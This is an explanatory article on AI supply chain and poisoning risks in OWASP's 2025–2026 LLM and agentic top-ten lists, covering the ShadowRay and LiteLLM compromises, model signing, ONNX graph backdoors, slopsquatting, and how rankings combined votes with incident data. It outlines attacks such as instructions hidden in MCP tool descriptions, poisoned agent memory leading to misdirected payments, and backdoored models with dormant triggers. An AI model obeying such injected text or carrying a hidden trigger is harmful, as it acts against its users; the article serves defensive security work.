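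Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes how attackers used the disputed flaw to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords. The first signs of activity date from September 2023. Attackers could also have used Hugging Face tokens on the compromised servers to overwrite existing models, so a break-in at one company could have spread to everyone who used its models. OWASP says attackers are believed to have exploited all five flaws, but Oligo reports attacks through only the disputed one.

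This difference matters for OWASP's advice because there was no patch for companies to install. A bill of materials would have shown that they used Ray, but many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed flaws. The effective defences were a firewall and a login requirement in front of the dashboard, and neither is among the ten mitigations in LLM03:2025.

In November 2025 Oligo found a second campaign using the same flaw, and eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes an estimate that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, which is not a count of servers compromised. Later that month Anyscale added token authentication in Ray 2.52.0, but it was still off by default in August 2026, according to Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. Patching alone is enough to fix a separate flaw, also addressed in that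 release, that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since listed as exploited.

### What hashes, signatures and inventories can prove

Much of OWASP's advice on models involves collecting evidence about them. Each kind of evidence answers a narrow question:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the version someone hashed | Who made that version, or whether it was safe |
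| Signature | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether the signer trained on clean data |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier listed | Whether the list is complete, or the components are safe |
| Benchmark score | How the model did on a particular test | How it behaves on other inputs |

A signature covers only the signed files. Many publishers sign a model's weights but not its templates and settings, which can also change how the model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

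A signature can also stop applying when someone compresses the model. People who run models on their own computers usually use quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. A third party often makes these copies, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. The third party can sign the copy, but this doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original.

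Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. To verify a copy, an outsider would repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical. None of the 198 recorded enough information for this, mainly because the file format has no place for the software and hardware settings used.

This doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, but they wouldn't help if the original weights were malicious.

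### Model signing and AI bills of materials since 2025

In the 2025 edition, OWASP wrote that published models had no strong provenance assurances, which is now less true. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model signing library, developed with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, to build signing into the site.

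The checking of model signatures has lagged behind the signing of models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up verification themselves when their servers download models. Tools to automate this exist, including one that Red Hat distributes. Until operators use them, a server may load a tampered model even if the publisher signed the original.

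OWASP has expanded its work on inventories too. CycloneDX has reached version 1.7, and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) came out in March. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) reports that the project also took over a tool that generates an AI bill of materials for models on Hugging Face. The tool produces a CycloneDX file and scores how complete it is. The score doesn't measure whether the information is true, so a fake repository with a copied model card could probably score as well as the original.

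In June 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published the minimum elements that an AI bill of materials should contain. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes these elements as voluntary in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

None of this evidence shows that a model behaves well, so developers still have to test it. OWASP cautions that people can fine-tune models to pass published benchmarks. In one of its scenarios, an attacker removes a model's safety features, trains it to do well on insurance tasks and safety tests, and adds narrow triggers for harmful behaviour. OWASP recommends extensive red teaming for the intended use. This is better than trusting a public score because the attacker can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, but it may still miss a backdoor if the testers never try its trigger.

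## The 2026 list: new rankings, incident data and risks from agents

Most of OWASP's 2025 advice applies before an application goes live, when developers choose models, datasets and packages. But AI agents can also take in new components and data while they run, because they carry out tasks with software tools and often store notes for later. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 and a third edition of the LLM list in August 2026.

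### Tools and stored memory in the agentic list

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications to December 9, 2025. The LLM list covers models as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, use tools and memory, and affect other systems. Two entries in the agentic list extend risks from the LLM list.

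ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, extends supply chain risk to the tools, prompt templates and other agents that an agent relies on. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server gives the agent a written description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. Someone who controls the server can hide instructions in that description without touching the model's weights. They can also change the description after a developer has approved it, so checking a tool only at installation is not enough. OWASP's examples include a real package that posed as a connector for the email service Postmark and secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. OWASP's advice includes fixing the exact version of each component and having a way to disable a compromised one everywhere at once.

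ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false or malicious material in the information an agent stores and retrieves. The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but Invicti points out that an injection written to persistent memory affects every later session that reads it. For example, an accounting agent might read a false email saying a supplier has changed its bank details, and save this as a fact. Weeks later, the agent could pay the wrong account on behalf of a user who never saw the email.

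Poisoning an agent's memory falls between prompt injection and data poisoning, because the effect lasts but the model's weights stay the same, so scanning the model would not detect it. Recovery is easier than with a poisoned model because the operator can delete the false memory, but they must first find it and anything the agent has since derived from it. OWASP therefore recommends separating memory by user and task, recording where each item came from and letting unverified items expire.

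### LiteLLM: attackers got in through a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published two backdoored versions of it on the Python registry PyPI. Indusface's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* traces the attack back to stolen credentials at Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. The attack had four steps:

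1. Attackers used the stolen credentials to tamper with Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system ran the tampered scanner, which gave the attackers LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI.
3. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions under LiteLLM's real name.
4. Systems that installed the newest version during the next 40 minutes or so received the malicious code.

Indusface says that more than 40,000 "AI pipelines", meaning automated systems that depended on the package, were exposed. This figure is not a count of confirmed thefts, nor of companies, since one company can run many pipelines.

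The attackers used the project's genuine account, so checking the publisher would not have helped. They also did not need to alter a model. A developer who had pinned an earlier version and its hash would have been safe. So would one who waited a day before installing new releases, though waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first.

OWASP recommends scanning for vulnerabilities, but in this case the attackers got in through the scanner. Scanning is still worthwhile. A scanner doesn't need the credentials for publishing a package, so LiteLLM could have run it in a separate environment without them.

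### LLM04:2026, Supply Chain

The new edition has 122 pages, compared with 46 in the last one, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. OWASP (2026) dates its download page August 3. But Eric (2026), in an overview for the Taiwanese technology site iThome, noted that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on August 12.

In the 2026 edition, the supply chain includes third-party models, training data, adapters and model files, according to a summary SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, adds conversion services and the software that runs models for users. All of these already appeared in the 2025 entry or its scenarios.

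OWASP has broadened its warning about file formats and now says that switching from pickle to a safer format reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Its example is ONNX, a format that stores a model's weights together with its computational graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. An attacker can add operations that look for a trigger and change the output when it appears. The trained weights can stay the same, so a developer checking the model against the original would have to compare the graphs as well as the weights.

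HackerDNA also describes slopsquatting, which exploits the fact that coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an assistant often invents the same plausible name, an attacker can register that name on a public registry and wait for developers to install the package. OWASP described this attack in 2025, but under LLM09:2025, Misinformation. It fits better under the supply chain entry, because the defence is to check a package before installing it, whoever suggested it.

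Invicti says the entry "includes artifact-trust failure" but does not define the term. An artifact is a file such as a saved model, so the term probably refers to trusting a file because of its source or format without checking its contents. The ONNX example fits that reading.

### LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning

HackerDNA describes poisoning in the 2026 edition as the corruption of data or model artifacts, whereas the 2025 definition covered only data. If this description follows OWASP's wording closely, the new definition clearly includes editing a model's weights directly, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration.

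The entry covers pre-training, fine-tuning, creating embeddings, retrieval, and systems that keep learning from new content after release. The last two matter most for agents because an outsider may be able to supply the content they use at any time. They also overlap more with other entries. Eric lists contamination of a document collection under LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and an agent's poisoned memory could also fall under ASI06.

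Mend's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* agrees with Invicti that the poisoning entry absorbed "fine-tuning subversion", but CyberSaint places it under LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure. That is probably a mistake, because hidden context is text that an application gives a model without showing it to the user, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights. None of the three explains the term, but it seems to mean using fine-tuning to make a model behave badly, for example by removing its safety training. In 2025 OWASP put a scenario of this kind in the supply chain entry.

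HackerDNA stresses that owners can't patch a poisoned model like ordinary software and have to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. This is slightly too strong for an entry that also covers retrieval, because an operator can delete a poisoned document. But it fairly describes a backdoor in the weights, which further training doesn't reliably remove.

According to Eric, the mitigations still mostly involve managing data, but they also include sandboxing and anomaly detection. HackerDNA adds that because backdoors can lie dormant, behavioural testing alone is weak evidence that a model is clean. This warning fits the experiments on sleeper agents better than the 2025 advice did.

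Some published tables swap the supply chain and poisoning entries. Cyber Security News lists poisoning as LLM04 and supply chain as LLM05, and also gets sixth to tenth place wrong. HackerDNA, which checked its ranking against OWASP's release and source files, puts supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth, as do SC Media and Invicti.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories. ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 of the records, or 86%, contained enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

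Votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP gives votes more weight because it considers the list a consensus product and thinks one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. It considers a one-quarter weight enough to move an entry when votes and incidents differ widely.

The votes and incident records differed most over misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident records. It rose from ninth to seventh on the list. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Votes and incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second.

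These results show that OWASP can't simply have averaged the two rankings. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, prompt injection would have scored at best:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If both rankings placed sensitive information disclosure second, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores instead, so a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the incident records.

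Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Supply chain still ranks directly above poisoning. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports how votes and incidents separately ranked the two entries, so it is unclear whether the new data helped or hurt either one.

A lower rank does not show that a risk has shrunk, because a risk can grow and still fall in the list if others grow more. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safe. The same reasoning applies to supply chain and poisoning risks.

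### What the incident records can miss

Public vulnerability databases suit flaws in software packages. A researcher finds a flaw, names the affected versions and reports it, and the database gives it an identifier. A backdoor in a model's weights is much less likely to end up in these databases. Its victims may never see the trigger, and if the model gives a harmful answer, they may take it for an ordinary mistake. Even a developer who suspects a backdoor may be unable to prove that anyone tampered with the model.

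A low incident count for poisoning would be weak evidence of low risk, though this is an inference and not an OWASP finding. A high count for the supply chain would be better evidence that attacks happen, but part of the difference between the two counts would come from how easily people can detect and report each kind of incident.

OWASP gives a different explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as writing, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". A count of hidden backdoors could instead be low because nobody notices them.

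Successful defence could plausibly explain the low incident count, but the data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims didn't report attacks. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes it harder to credit the low count to defence. Likewise, the missing records of poisoning mean that there could be hidden attacks, but they don't show that there are many.

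Votes are biased too. Mend argues that practitioners pay most attention to risks that involve an attacker, including poisoning, and too little to models that are simply wrong. Researchers have published striking poisoning experiments, such as one in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and these may have made voters more worried than real attacks justify. So the vote may overstate the risk of poisoning while the records understate it, and giving each a fixed weight doesn't show how large either error is.

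The entries also overlap, so the totals depend on where the classifiers put cases such as a poisoned public dataset. The number of incidents doesn't measure harm either. The LiteLLM compromise had a wide reach but could appear as a single record, as could a minor flaw that nobody exploited.

New reporting rules may produce more data, but mainly about software. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The law covers products, not how companies deploy agents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*. A company that doesn't know its model has a backdoor would also have nothing to report.

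### Limiting the damage from a poisoned agent

OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". Excessive agency rose to third on the list for the same reason. OWASP traces this risk to tools that can do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and irreversible actions allowed without human approval.

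According to Constantin, Wilson recommends that developers give agents read-only tools where possible, run each request with the user's own limited permissions, put a policy check between the model and other systems, and ask a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. Constantin notes that Wilson works for a security company, but the advice is sound for poisoning too. Hu and colleagues proposed similar limits for agents that might carry a backdoor.

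These limits don't prevent every attack. A poisoned model needs no special permissions to steer a user towards one company's products. A malicious package may run before the model receives a request, and Eric reports OWASP's caution that some supply chain attacks cause harm directly, without relying on the application's other weaknesses. Eric found that limits on individual requests were central to the defences for six of the ten risks, but not for supply chain or poisoning, where developers still need to check what enters the system.

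Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair security problems. He told ReversingLabs that developers can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs with every run, and should invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This would work well for faults that recur often, but it is a poor substitute for restrictions if an agent has a backdoor, because the agent may do serious damage the first time the trigger appears.
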